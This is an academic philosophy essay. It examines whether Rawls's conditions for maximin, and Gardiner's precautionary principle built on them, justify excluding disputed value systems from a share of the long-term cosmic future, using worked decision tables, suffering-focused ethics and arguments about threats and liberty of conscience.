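# Do Rawls's conditions for maximin hold when deciding which values share the cosmic future?

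## Maximin, its three conditions and the choice they are tested on

Maximin is a rule for choosing between options without knowing how they will turn out. The chooser compares the worst possible outcome of each option and takes the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The rule comes from decision theory and entered moral and political philosophy largely through John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (revised edition 1999, first published 1971), which uses it to organise an argument for certain principles of a just society.

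Rawls defended maximin only for situations that meet three conditions: the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and would risk intolerable outcomes by following another rule. In 2006 Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher who works on climate change, based a precautionary principle on the same conditions.

Neither man was writing about dividing the cosmos, but the conditions bear on it. Suppose that people, or agents acting for them, one day share out the resources of the long-term future, including those of other stars, among groups that disagree about what is good. Some of these groups will hold views that look abhorrent to nearly everyone else. Such a group might do terrible things with its share, but its view might also be right. Maximin seems to favour refusing it a share, since the worst result of giving one looks worse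 than the worst result of refusing. How much weight that deserves depends on whether the three conditions hold in a case so unlike the one Rawls had in mind. No published work appears to have tested them on it, so a verdict has to be argued from the separate parts and can't rely on the authority of either philosopher.

### Maximin and expected value

The usual rival to maximin is the rule to choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In symbols, the expected value of option *i* is the sum of *p(j)* × *g(i,j)* over all circumstances *j*, where *p(j)* is the probability of circumstance *j* and *g(i,j)* is the value of option *i* in that circumstance. An option with one chance in four of yielding 100 and three in four of yielding 20 has an expected value of 25 + 15 = 40. Maximin compares only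 the options' worst outcomes, so it doesn't need the probabilities that this calculation requires.

In a footnote Rawls illustrated maximin with a table of gains and losses, in hundreds of dollars, for three decisions under three possible circumstances.

| Decision | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −7 | 8 | 12 |
| Second | −8 | 7 | 14 |
| Third | 5 | 6 | 8 |

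The revised edition gives −5 as the lowest entry for the third decision, but the accompanying text describes a gain of five hundred dollars, so the entry should be 5. Maximin favours the third decision with either number. If the entry is 5 and the three circumstances are equally likely, expected value favours it too, since it averages about 6.3 and each of the others about 4.3. The cautious choice then gives up no expected value, so the example cannot show what is controversial about maximin.

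The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares two options. The first yields 7 in one scenario and 6 in the other, while the second yields 15 and 5 respectively. Maximin selects the first because its worst outcome is 6 rather than 5, which gives up a chance of 15 to avoid losing one unit. If the scenario with the 15 has a probability of 99%, the expected values are 6.99 for the first option and 14.90 for the second. The first has the higher expected value only if that probability is below one in nine.

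Decision theorists say that someone who knows such probabilities faces risk, while someone who knows the possible outcomes but has no usable probabilities for them faces uncertainty. Expected value cannot be calculated under uncertainty, but maximin can still be used. Maximin also requires less information about value, because it needs only a ranking of the outcomes from worst to best, whereas expected value needs numbers in which the size of the differences is meaningful. Needing so little information is maximin's main attraction when information is short. It is also why maximin can go so badly wrong, since a chooser who does know something about the probabilities, or about how much better the good outcomes are, has to ignore that knowledge.

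### The original position and the three conditions

Rawls turned to maximin while asking which principles should govern the basic institutions of a society. He started from a thought experiment called the original position, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes as a hypothetical agreement among free and equal persons. The parties choose principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". They know the general facts of psychology, economics and the other sciences, but not their own class, race, sex, talents, religion or even what they value in life, so nobody can tailor the principles to their own advantage. Rawls argued that the parties would agree on equal basic liberties for all, and would allow inequalities of wealth and authority only under fair equality of opportunity and only where these improve the position of the worst off. He thought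 they would prefer this to the principle of average utility, under which institutions should make average well-being as high as possible.

Rawls observed that a person would choose these principles for a society in which an enemy was going to assign him his place, though the parties do not believe they have such an enemy. The comparison shows that someone who followed maximin would choose the principles, but it doesn't explain why anyone in the original position should follow maximin. Rawls did not simply stipulate that the parties would. He remarked in 1974 that such a stipulation "would indeed have been no argument at all" (quoted in Mandle 2015, *Maximin rule of choice*).

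Rawls gave a different argument in section 26 of the book. He began by conceding that maximin is "not, in general, a suitable guide for choices under uncertainty". He held that it can be suitable when the situation has three features, each of which makes up for something that maximin leaves out.

The most obvious thing maximin leaves out is probability, so a chooser who follows it needs some reason to sharply discount any estimate of the likelihoods. Rawls had in mind situations in which knowledge of them is impossible or "at best extremely insecure". He added that it is more reasonable to distrust probabilistic calculation when the decision is fundamental and the chooser will have to justify it to others.

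Maximin also leaves out everything an option offers above its worst outcome. The condition on gains therefore requires that the chooser care "very little, if anything" for what he might gain above the guaranteed minimum, which is the worst outcome of the option that maximin selects.

The remaining condition is that the rejected options have outcomes "that one can hardly accept", so that choosing one of them involves grave risks. If the worst outcome of every option were merely disappointing, there would be little reason to focus on worst outcomes.

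Rawls held that the original position has all of these features to a high degree. Behind the veil, the parties have no basis for estimating what kind of society theirs is or where in it they will end up, and they know that their descendants will live with the result. His principles secure their liberties and a satisfactory standard of life, which they do not want to risk for greater wealth. Under the principle of utility, they might end up in a society that restricts some people's liberty for the greater benefit of the rest. He thought the parties know even less than a table of numbers suggests, because they cannot list the possible circumstances, let alone assign them probabilities. He therefore claimed only that his principles are related to maximin.

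Rawls wrote that the conditions "work most effectively in combination", and removing them one at a time shows why. A driver who chooses a mountain road for its slightly better view accepts a chance of death for a trifling gain, but nobody thinks the driver irrational, because the chance is known and tiny. A patient with a fatal illness may sensibly try a treatment with unknown odds and dreadful side effects, because the possible gain above the guaranteed minimum is the patient's life. Someone who knows nothing about the odds in a game for pennies has no reason to be careful. Each of these people meets at most two of the conditions, and maximin is a poor guide for each of them, or at least no better than a coin toss.

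Rawls also described a family of cases in which maximin gives unreasonable results. One option yields either 0 or *n*, and the other yields either 1/*n* or 1. However large *n* becomes, maximin favours the second option, because its worst outcome, 1/*n*, is always more than 0. If *n* is a million, the chooser gives up a possible million to secure a millionth. Rawls conceded that beyond some point it would be irrational to keep following the rule. He argued that such possibilities do not arise for a theory of justice, because equal liberty, fair opportunity and a competitive economy limit the gaps between people. That defence applies to societies, and as far as anyone knows, no comparable mechanism limits the stakes when the resources are those of other stars.

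Rawls says in a footnote that he borrowed the conditions from the economist William Fellner's *Probability and Profit* (1965). His own contribution was the argument that the original position satisfies them.

When Rawls restated his theory in 2001, he changed the weight he gave each condition and said that they need not all hold in full. If the rejected options have altogether intolerable outcomes and the guaranteed minimum is reasonably satisfactory, the condition on probabilities need only hold in part. He gave that condition a minor role, mainly to avoid disputes in the theory of probability, and rested his case on the other two. He also agreed with the economist John Harsanyi, one of his critics, that maximin would be irrational as a general rule of decision.

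The 2001 text also changes the condition on gains. The earlier text ties it to what the chooser cares about, while the later one says it holds when the guaranteed minimum is itself quite satisfactory. People with a quite satisfactory minimum usually care little about gaining more, but there are exceptions. A retired doctor may find her pension quite satisfactory and still care a great deal about a fortune a thousand times as large, if she meant to spend it on ending malaria. People would make the choice about the cosmic future very largely for the sake of others, so they too could have enough for themselves and still have reason to want more.

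### Gardiner's precautionary principle

Precautionary principles have a separate history, mostly in environmental law. The best known, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, bars states from citing a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Critics object that a principle this open-ended is useless, because someone can always imagine a disaster that an activity might cause, and often another that forbidding it might cause.

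Gardiner responded in 2006 by limiting the principle to cases that meet the three conditions, and he called the result the Rawlsian Core Precautionary Principle. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a decision-maker should follow maximin when knowledge of the likelihoods is impossible or very insecure, potential gains above the guaranteed minimum matter relatively little, and the options that maximin rules out have unacceptable outcomes. Gardiner added a requirement that the outcomes considered be in some adequate sense realistic, so that only credible threats count.

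Another complaint about maximin shows the purpose of the added demand for realism. Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, pointed out that humanity can never wholly remove the chance of its own extinction, since a change in the physical vacuum that began in a remote galaxy might reach the Earth at any moment. Every option then includes the same catastrophe, so maximin favours whichever is most enjoyable just before the end. By that rule, we should all start partying. Excluding far-fetched threats avoids this absurd result, but it requires a threshold for what counts as realistic. The natural measure would be probability, which the chooser is supposed to lack. Whether a given value system poses a realistic threat is a separate question, and the answer affects whether any option has an acceptable worst outcome.

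Gardiner's everyday example is insurance. A householder who insures against fire pays a modest premium, which matters relatively little to her, to avoid a realistic threat of ruin that she could hardly accept. The example fits the condition on probabilities less well, because insurers set premiums from records of past fires. Usable frequencies therefore exist, even if the householder has never seen them and could not say how far they apply to her own home. Expected value can also explain the purchase if the last hundred thousand dollars she owns matter more to her than another hundred thousand would. The example therefore shows that maximin agrees with common sense, but not that common sense depends on it.

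Gardiner designed the principle for climate change, and his *Ethics and climate change* (2010) checks that case against each condition. Some of the projected effects are severe enough to be morally unacceptable. Whether the condition on probabilities holds depends on whether one trusts the available figures. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change attaches probabilities to many of its projections, but most of these probabilities express expert judgment and do not come directly from causal mechanisms. The condition holds for anyone who distrusts them, because that person faces uncertainty. Those who accept them face risk instead, but the probabilities are high enough to justify serious action without maximin.

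The condition on gains gave Gardiner the most trouble. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein had objected that it confines the principle to trivial cases, and that it fails for climate change because cutting emissions costs a great deal of money. Gardiner replied that a high monetary cost does not settle whether the condition is met. If humanity could rule out a climate catastrophe and guarantee everyone a decent life by accumulating luxury goods two years later, the delay might cost an enormous amount of money, and people might still care little about that loss compared with what they gained. He granted that working out when gains matter little would be a substantial project in ethics.

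His reply succeeds because the forgone gains are luxuries for people whose decent life is already secure. If the two years' delay had held up the cure for a common disease, losing the same sum of money would have mattered much more. So whether the condition holds depends on what people could gain above the guaranteed minimum and who would gain it, as well as on whether the minimum is comfortable.

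Gardiner also suggested that many parties to disputes about precaution could agree that maximin is reasonable when the conditions hold, and that they really disagree about whether the conditions do hold. This point matters more here than his verdict on climate, because we can approach other decisions the same way, including ones he never considered, by taking the conditions as given and examining whether the case meets them.

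Two objections bear on whether the conditions can be extended in this way. Thalos (2009), in *There is no core to precaution*, denied that any one decision rule captures precaution. Gardiner had claimed that his principle fits our intuitions about some central cases, including environmental ones. Thalos argued that a handful of practices from navigation, taken together, fit those intuitions better. These practices do not overlap, each suits a different stage between meeting a dilemma and resolving it, and they cannot be ranked as stronger or weaker versions of the same thing. It would be odd, for example, to ask whether posting a lookout before any danger is in sight is more precautionary than lowering the boats after the hull has failed.

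Even if most of this is right, the conditions can still be useful. If precaution has no core, Gardiner chose the wrong name, and his principle applies less widely than he hoped. But someone making a single choice between fixed options, under the conditions he listed, may still do well to look to the worst outcomes. Forms of precaution may also differ less deeply than Thalos supposed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most formulations of a precautionary principle share the elements of uncertainty, possible harm and action to prevent it. These shared elements are too general to single out maximin, however. The objection still has force on timing, because a navigator's precautions mostly depend on the ship still being able to change course. If the people making a decision can delay or revise it, finding out more may be wiser than taking any option that maximin would pick from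 those now available.

Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024) argue in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* that maximin is hard to carry over from a thought experiment to the real world. The original position has, in effect, one decision-maker, who chooses between two well-defined alternatives under ignorance that the philosopher has stipulated. In climate policy, billions of people in very different situations make the relevant decisions, nobody knows in enough detail what a working global energy system without fossil fuels would look like, and the measures against warming may carry catastrophic risks of their own. A principle that contrasts one dangerous option with one safe and fairly cheap option therefore omits the difficult task of weighing the risks on every side.

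This suggests that the conditions seldom hold as neatly in practice as on paper, but it does not refute the claim that maximin is reasonable when they do hold. The concern applies at least as strongly to the cosmic case, because no existing body can allocate galaxies and nobody can say in advance what a group would do with one over a billion years. Any tidy version of the choice is a thought experiment, and its conclusions apply to real decisions only to the extent that its stipulations hold for them.

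### A share of the cosmic future

The choice is whether to include or exclude a value system, which is a more or less complete view of what is good, held by a group or an agent that would use resources to pursue it. Examples include a religious movement with a plan for the whole of society and a school of utilitarians who want to fill the universe with happy minds. Including a value system means giving its holders a share of future resources to use as they see fit, and excluding it means giving them none. The question arises only for systems whose claim is in dispute, since few people would hesitate to include a system they were sure was good or to exclude one they were sure was monstrous.

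How much there might be to share depends on cosmology and technology. The reachable universe is the region that life from Earth could reach before cosmic expansion carries the rest away. Bostrom put its radius at 4.74 gigaparsecs, or about 15 billion light years, and gave two lower bounds on the life it could support. If the inhabitants remain biological humans, it could support at least 10^34 years of human life. If most future minds are emulations, meaning software that reproduces the working of a human brain, it could support at least 10^54 years of experience.

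Both numbers follow from simple assumptions. For biological life, Bostrom supposed that there is one habitable planet for every thousand stars and that each such planet supports a billion people for a billion years. That gives 10^18 life-years per habitable planet, or an average of 10^15 per star, so a total of 10^34 requires about 10^19 stars. For emulations, he supposed that one star can power 10^42 computer operations a second, that emulating a brain takes 10^17, and that stars last five billion years on average. One star could then run 10^25 minds at a time and sustain about 5 × 10^34 life-years in all, so about 2 × 10^19 stars would give a total of 10^54. The two estimates differ by a factor of 10^20, and nearly all of that difference comes from the assumption about technology.

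Bostrom acknowledged that the habitability figures are guesses, but an error of a few orders of magnitude would barely change the conclusion. One millionth of the smaller total for the reachable universe is still 10^28 life-years. That is ten billion times the 10^18 life-years the Earth could support on his more modest assumption of a billion people for a billion years.

Bostrom got from a count of life-years to a measure of value by assuming that lives usually have positive value and that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one. On this linear view, twice the resources, equally well used, give twice the value, without limit. On a bounded view, total value approaches a ceiling, and beyond some point further galaxies add almost nothing. The choice can therefore matter enormously on one view and very little on another, even with the same number of life-years. Counting life-years also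 leaves out the possibility that matters most to those who fear inclusion, which is that the owner of a share will fill it with lives not worth living.

If people could take a share back after seeing what its owner did with it, a mistake would be harmful but temporary. The decision is much graver if it leads to lock-in, an event after which values, institutions or shares of resources can hardly be changed. Bostrom counted such outcomes among existential catastrophes. In one type, which he called flawed realization, humanity reaches the height of its technical powers in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". He suggested that pervasive surveillance and chemical control of the brain might make it impossible to overthrow a regime. He also thought that most of the largest threats to humanity's future depend on technologies that might arrive within decades, including machine intelligence.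 If he is right, people now alive may have to make some permanent choices about the future.

Lock-in makes the cosmic choice more like the original position in one respect. As Steigleder and colleagues emphasise, the parties there must live with their decision and cannot revise it. Most real policies allow some correction, but a permanent division of the reachable universe might not. In another respect, lock-in makes the choice less like the original position. The parties behind the veil know what they need to protect, namely their liberties and a decent share of income and wealth, but not where in society they will stand. People deciding about a disputed value system are unsure what is worth protecting. Part of their difficulty is factual, since they cannot foresee what the group would do. The rest is moral uncertainty, or doubt about which moral view is correct, and it would remain even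 if they knew all of the group's plans.

Two errors are possible. Wrongful inclusion gives a share to a value system whose holders use it to do grave harm. They might create vast numbers of conscious beings to serve them and be indifferent to those beings' suffering. Wrongful exclusion denies a share to a value system whose holders would have done great good with it. History gives some reason to take wrongful exclusion seriously, because many powerful people once found demands that most people now accept, such as the abolition of slavery, absurd or dangerous. Wrongful exclusion is also harder to notice. The victims of wrongful inclusion exist and suffer, but wrongful exclusion may leave nobody to complain, because the people who would have lived well never come to exist.

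### The base table

A small table makes the conflict between the two decision rules exact. It covers one disputed value system, which is either abhorrent or right.

| | The system is abhorrent | The system is right |
|---|---|---|
| **Exclude** | 10 | 10 |
| **Include** | −100 | 1,000 |

Zero stands for a future with nothing good or bad in it. Exclusion yields 10 in both columns, because the disputed system receives nothing and the resources go to uses that everyone agrees are moderately good. Inclusion yields a future that is either ten times as bad as that one is good or a hundred times better. The numbers are illustrative, and others would be just as defensible.

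The worst outcome of exclusion is 10 and the worst outcome of inclusion is −100, so a chooser who follows maximin excludes and is guaranteed at least 10. Let *p* be the probability that the system is right. Exclusion has an expected value of 10 whatever *p* is. Inclusion has an expected value of 1,000*p* − 100(1 − *p*), or 1,100*p* − 100, which exceeds 10 when *p* is greater than 110/1,100, or 10%. For example, the expected value of inclusion is −45 when *p* is 5% and 120 when *p* is 20%.

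Wrongful inclusion would leave the world 110 below the guaranteed minimum, and rightful inclusion would put it 990 above. If *L* is the loss and *G* the gain, inclusion has the higher expected value when *p* exceeds *L*/(*L* + *G*), which is 10% here. This threshold depends heavily on the values assigned to the outcomes. If the abhorrent outcome is valued at −1,000 instead of −100, the threshold rises to about 50%, and at −10,000 it is 91%. If the abhorrent outcome stays at −100 but the good outcome is valued at a million, the threshold falls to roughly one in nine thousand.

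A chooser who follows maximin excludes under every one of these changes, and would do so even if the system were 99.9% likely to be right. They would also exclude if the abhorrent outcome improved from −100 to 9, so that inclusion risked losing one unit for a chance to gain 990. The base table would then resemble the cases with 0 and *n* that Rawls himself thought ruled out any unrestricted use of maximin. If the rule is worth considering in the original table, it must be because of the three conditions.

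Each condition corresponds to a part of the table. The condition on probabilities holds if nobody can estimate *p* well enough to say which side of the threshold it is on, which requires less than total ignorance of *p*. The condition on gains holds if the difference between 10 and 1,000 matters little. The condition on unacceptable outcomes holds if −100 is intolerable, but it gives a reason to use maximin only if 10 is tolerable. Gardiner's demand for realism also applies to the −100, which must represent an outcome that could credibly happen.

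Giving both cells in the top row the same value is a substantive assumption. If the system is abhorrent, exclusion avoids a disaster. If the system is right, exclusion is one of the two errors, and it results in a world worth 10 instead of one worth 1,000. With the same value in both cells, wrongful exclusion appears only as 990 units of forgone good rather than as a bad outcome, and maximin gives forgone good no weight.

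## The view that caution favours exclusion

In the base table, the worst result of inclusion is worth −100, so a high enough probability that the system is right can justify the risk. People who think caution favours exclusion dispute that number. They hold that some outcomes are so bad that no amount of good makes up for them, and that a future in which a cruel or indifferent group owns galaxies might contain such outcomes. If they are right, the three conditions fit the choice much better than they do with the table's values.

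### Downside-focused ethics

This position usually rests on a downside-focused view of ethics, which puts preventing very bad outcomes ahead of bringing about very good ones. Most downside-focused views are versions of suffering-focused ethics. In *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016), Lukas Gloor used that term for views that give primary or particular importance to preventing suffering. Most such views are pluralistic, so their holders can also value happiness, knowledge or freedom. Gloor presented four separate intuitions in support, and held that any one of them can be enough to make suffering a moral priority.

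Whether a view is downside-focused depends on facts as well as values. Someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally will still concentrate on preventing suffering if the future offers far more opportunities to prevent it than to create happiness. Someone who gives suffering twice the weight may concentrate on creating happiness if great happiness is easy to produce. Others care most about violations of rights rather than suffering.

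Vinding (2020), in *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, asks readers to imagine walking past a house where someone is in torment, which they could relieve at no risk to themselves. Walking on to pursue some other aim seems about as wrong as an act can be, and the case for helping seems even stronger when readers imagine being the person inside. Vinding then asks whether it should matter who is suffering or how far away they are. If neither matters, the same priority extends to beings in other galaxies. But the example isn't enough to support exclusion, because the passer-by gives up almost nothing by helping, whereas excluding a value system may lose all the good it would have done.

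*The weight of suffering* (Mogensen 2023) sets out an argument from plausible principles about value to the conclusion that no amount of happiness in other people can compensate for some depths of suffering. This claim applies even when preventing such suffering means giving up a great deal of happiness. Southan's *Summary* of the paper calls the view lexical threshold negative utilitarianism. "Lexical" refers to dictionary order, where a later letter never makes up for an earlier one. Mogensen examines what people would have to accept in order to reject the view, but he does not recommend it. His paper shows that the view has serious support and leaves open whether it is true.

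The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* considers suffering in the far future. S-risks, or suffering risks, are "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts". Such suffering might be a side effect of a large project or result from natural processes. It might also be deliberate, if beings who want to cause harm have influence over many resources. Including such beings would give them that influence, and very few of them could cause a disaster. If every person received an equal share and one in a million wanted to torment others, those few would own a millionth of the reachable universe, and even that fraction could support vastly more life than the Earth.

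### Harms that no gain can outweigh

The base table seems to fail the condition on gains, since inclusion might yield 1,000 instead of 10. Aldred's *Justifying precautionary policies* (2013) proposes a reading on which the condition can still hold. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, some outcomes are so bad that potential gains cannot outweigh them. Even enormous gains could then count for little compared with what the chooser would have to risk for them.

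Aldred calls two outcomes incommensurable when nobody could measure their values precisely on a common numerical scale, even knowing all the facts. Aldred calls them incomparable when nobody can even rank them. Maximin requires only a ranking, so it can handle incommensurable outcomes but not incomparable ones.

Aldred's example is climate policy, with three possible outcomes: a climate catastrophe, slower economic growth because of the cost of cutting emissions, and a lucky future with neither the catastrophe nor the cost. People can compare slower growth with the lucky future because both are largely matters of income. The catastrophe is not, and Aldred argues that it would be worse than slower growth, however much the emissions cuts reduced growth. The cosmic choice has the same structure if exclusion corresponds to slower growth, rightful inclusion to the lucky future and wrongful inclusion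 to the catastrophe.

A single number cannot represent a harm of this sort, because a large enough good outcome will restore the case for inclusion however far below zero the abhorrent outcome lies. If the −100 becomes −1,000,000, for instance, a good outcome of about nine million brings the threshold back to 10%. Each cell therefore needs two numbers. In the version below, the first measures suffering too severe for any gain to outweigh, and the second measures everything else.

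| | The system is abhorrent | The system is right |
|---|---|---|
| **Exclude** | (0, 10) | (0, 10) |
| **Include** | (−1, 0) | (0, 1,000) |

The chooser compares the first numbers and looks at the second only to break a tie. If *p* is the probability that the system is right, the expected value of exclusion is (0, 10) and that of inclusion is (−(1 − *p*), 1,000*p*). Exclusion is better for every *p* below 1, even if the 1,000 is replaced with a trillion. Expected value now agrees with maximin, and the chooser doesn't need to know *p*. This result depends on the zeros in the top row, which are correct only if exclusion carries no risk of such suffering.

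Aldred argues that uncertainty and incommensurability can together justify precaution, with more of one making up for less of the other, so he doesn't insist on absolute priority in every case. The original base table gives a rough idea of how this might work. If people know that *p* is 99%, exclusion has the higher expected value only if the abhorrent outcome is worse than −98,000, which is close to treating it as beyond compensation. If they know that *p* is 60%, anything worse than −1,475 is enough. If they can say nothing useful about *p*, anything worse than −980 might be enough, because the possible loss is then larger than the possible gain.

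The original table fails even this last test, because its loss is 110 and its gain is 990. Anyone defending exclusion therefore has to show that −100 greatly understates the harm, and can't simply appeal to maximin.

### Threats by groups that hold a share

So far the danger has come from what a group would want to do with its own share. A group might also do something it has no interest in for its own sake, because others would make concessions to prevent it. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill consider how groups with different values might trade with one another after very advanced AI arrives. They are hopeful about trade but think threats could undo much of its benefit.

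In their example, Bob cares about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can commit herself to mistreating many animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she would use for things he considers worthless. Whether he gives in or refuses, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without her. In an ordinary trade, by contrast, both parties prefer trading to not trading.

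Alice's threat works only if she has the means to carry it out and Bob believes that she would. A share of the cosmos provides the means. Forethought expects that superintelligent AI could make contracts unbreakable, so that groups that distrust each other could still trade. The same technology might let a group bind itself to carrying out a threat, which would give others reason to believe it.

Forethought argues that, on many moral views, carried-out threats could cancel most of the future's value even if they used only a small fraction of all resources. On a linear view, for example, a unit of resources might yield 1 unit of good when people use it well and *k* units of harm when someone uses it to carry out a threat. If threats take up a fraction *f* of resources, the total value is (1 − *f*) − *kf*, which reaches zero when *f* is 1/(1 + *k*). Threats would therefore cancel all the value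 by using half of all resources if *k* is 1, or 1% if *k* is 99.

The harm per unit could be large because the correct view gives suffering extra weight, or because extreme suffering takes fewer resources to produce than the happiness needed to balance it. A bounded view doesn't always avoid the problem. If good and bad have separate totals and only the good has a ceiling, further happy galaxies eventually add almost no value while the harm keeps growing. Forethought thinks such a future would probably be worse than nothing. The outlook is much better on bounded views that combine good and bad in one total and don't give the bad much more weight.

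Threats can do damage even if nobody carries them out. Forethought suggests that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to threaten others, and so could lose most of their resources to groups with fewer scruples. This makes it risky to include everyone and rely on bargaining to settle the outcome.

There are reasons not to put too much weight on this argument. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that they have not looked into threats in depth and that there is little public writing on them. They recommend trying hard to prevent threats, even if doing so has some downsides, but they don't conclude that anyone should be excluded, and they favour giving small shares to views that are easy to satisfy. Any group with a share could make threats, even one whose values everybody admires, so excluding a particular value system helps only if its holders are more likely than others to make threats.

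Defenders of exclusion can reply that a group indifferent to suffering loses only resources by causing it, whereas a group that minds suffering also damages something it cares about. Indifference therefore makes a threat to cause suffering easier to carry out and more credible. An enforceable ban on threats would be a more precise remedy than exclusion, but Forethought doubts that every group would agree to a legal system that could enforce one, or that such a system would last.

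### The conditions as defenders of exclusion see them

Defenders of exclusion can point out that there is no track record from which to estimate the probabilities, since nobody has observed a group controlling a galaxy, let alone for a billion years. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by Chisholm and Clarke that expected utility theory is useful only while probabilities and outcomes stay within the normal range of human experience. A one-off division of the cosmos is far outside that range, unlike fire insurance. More reflection may not settle the moral part of the question either. Forethought doubts that people who start from different values would converge on one view, even with superintelligent advisers. If Aldred is right, defenders of exclusion don't have to prove total ignorance of *p*, because the severity of the harm can make up for some knowledge of *p*.

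On gains, they can borrow McKinnon's argument about climate change, which the encyclopedia also describes. She compares taking unnecessary precautions, which wastes money that people could have spent on something better, with failing to take necessary ones, which could make it very hard to survive on Earth. She concludes that we should take the precautions even though we don't know how probable the catastrophe is. Wrongful exclusion would be like wasting the money, because the world would lose a great deal of good but those who lived in it would still live decently. The comparison works only if the 10 in the base table stands for decent lives.

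Some people also think that doing harm is worse than failing to do good, whatever the amounts. According to the encyclopedia, John (2007) holds that a government's obligation not to harm its population overrides its weaker obligation to benefit it. By that standard, giving a group the means to torment others is worse than denying another group the means to make people happy. The principle is harder to apply here than in ordinary regulation, because the group, not the people who gave it a share, would do the harm. A group denied any share of the future might also claim to have been harmed.

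The condition on unacceptable outcomes looks easiest to meet. Extreme suffering on the scale of galaxies is about as clear a case as anyone could describe, and lock-in makes it worse because nobody could step in later to stop it. Aldred (2012), in *Climate change uncertainty, irreversibility and the precautionary principle*, interprets irreversibility in terms of incommensurability, and suffering fits that interpretation well. A society can often rebuild lost wealth, but later prosperity doesn't undo what a victim went through. This side of the argument mostly assumes, rather than shows, that the worst outcome of exclusion is acceptable.

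Gardiner also required the threat to be realistic. The best evidence on this is how people already treat beings they care little about. Forethought notes that factory farming did not exist in 1900, and that by 2025 the number of land animals slaughtered in factory farms exceeded 70 billion. If those animals can suffer, then indifference and cheap technology were enough to cause enormous harm. This is some reason to think that a group with far better technology and no concern for its servants could do worse, though it is weak evidence of how likely any particular group is to do so.

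### Whether the size of a harm is enough

Much of this case depends on the claim that no gain could outweigh the worst result of inclusion. Critics can reply that this claim needs an argument beyond the size of the harm. In the cosmic choice, the good outcomes are as vast as the bad ones. If misery across a billion galaxies is a billion times as bad as misery in one, joy across a billion galaxies may be a billion times as good as joy in one, and scale would not change the balance between them.

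To get the result in the second table, defenders of exclusion need the claim that avoiding the harm always comes first. Incommensurability in Aldred's sense is a weaker claim, so it isn't enough either. Someone may be unable to measure a friendship and a career on one scale and still not think that the smallest benefit to the friendship outranks any success at work. Pointing out that no sum of money could compensate the victims doesn't help. Aldred argued in an earlier paper that many of the problems with cost-benefit analysis arise because money is the wrong measure, not because the values themselves are incommensurable.

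The stronger claim faces a well-known difficulty about gradual change. Suppose that one person's day of torture is less bad than a slightly milder day for each of a thousand people, that this is less bad than a milder day still for each of a million, and so on down to headaches. Enough happiness can surely outweigh any number of headaches, so if every step is correct, enough happiness can also outweigh the torture. A defender who rejects this conclusion must say that at some step the slightly milder suffering, however many people endure it, never becomes as bad as the suffering one step before. Any particular place to draw that line looks arbitrary. Critics can add that a religious movement could make the same kind of claim in the opposite direction, saying that no amount of suffering outweighs one saved soul, and demand a share of the future on that ground.

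The best answer is to drop the appeal to size and argue from the kind of harm. At some intensity, suffering may become unbearable, meaning that the sufferer would give up anything to make it stop. This threshold may be blurred, but it marks a change in what the victim can endure, not just a point on a scale of badness. The happiness meant to compensate for this suffering would also go to other people, who have no authority to accept the bargain for the victim. Rights provide a similar reason, because people can waive their own rights but not anyone else's. These arguments are open to dispute, as is the claim about saved souls, but they give grounds for priority that don't depend on the number of galaxies.

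Decision theory doesn't rule such priorities out. The philosopher Martin Peterson argued that the precautionary principle is incoherent, partly by assuming an Archimedean condition. Roughly, the condition is that some change in the likelihood of a catastrophe will always balance a given change in the likelihood of a lesser outcome. Boyer-Kassem's *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017) objects that incommensurable outcomes cast doubt on this condition, and conjectures that the principle can be coherent. But a coherent rule can still be unreasonable. One that always puts avoiding extreme suffering first would forbid a walk to the bakery if staying at home carried a very slightly smaller chance of such suffering. Defenders of exclusion therefore need Gardiner's demand for realism too.

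Their answer also means they can exclude fewer value systems. It applies to a group that might credibly create beings in unbearable pain or threaten to do so, but not to one that would cover its galaxies with shrines to its founder and harm nobody. Most other people would consider the shrines a colossal waste, but a large enough gain can outweigh waste.

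## The view that caution favours inclusion

For the builders of those shrines, exclusion would be the disaster, because they would lose everything they think is worth doing with the future, and the loss would be permanent if the decision were. The case for inclusion applies Rawls's three conditions for maximin to that loss. It starts from an argument about religious freedom, the part of his theory where maximin seems least odd.

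### Liberty of conscience

In section 33 of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls considers which principle the parties behind the veil would choose to govern religious and moral freedom. They must allow that they may have convictions they regard as absolutely binding, but they do not know what these are or whether most of their society shares them. Rawls thinks they would refuse an arrangement that let followers of the dominant doctrine persecute everyone else, even if each party was more likely than not to belong to the majority, because anyone who took that gamble would show that they did not take their convictions seriously.

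Rawls thought the parties would also refuse to let their freedom depend on the principle of utility. A utilitarian may reply that a correct calculation never favours persecution. Rawls answered that, if so, the parties might as well guarantee freedom from the start. They gain nothing by making it depend on a calculation, and they may lose a great deal if the result favours persecution after all.

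The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this case to show the force of the maximin argument. Believers care much less about extra wealth than about the freedom to practise their faith, and they could hardly accept being forced to conform. Even a nihilist with no convictions to protect has a reason to want the guarantee, since without it they might live in an intolerant religious society. The condition on probabilities matters very little here, because the conclusion holds even at better-than-even odds.

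Rawls extended the argument from religions to opposing moralities, but not to resources. Everyone can have freedom of worship at once, because one person's worship takes almost nothing from another's, whereas a galaxy that one group owns is unavailable to the others. The argument therefore applies to the cosmos only if a modest share can do for a value system roughly what freedom of worship does for a believer.

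### Whose values, and which are correct

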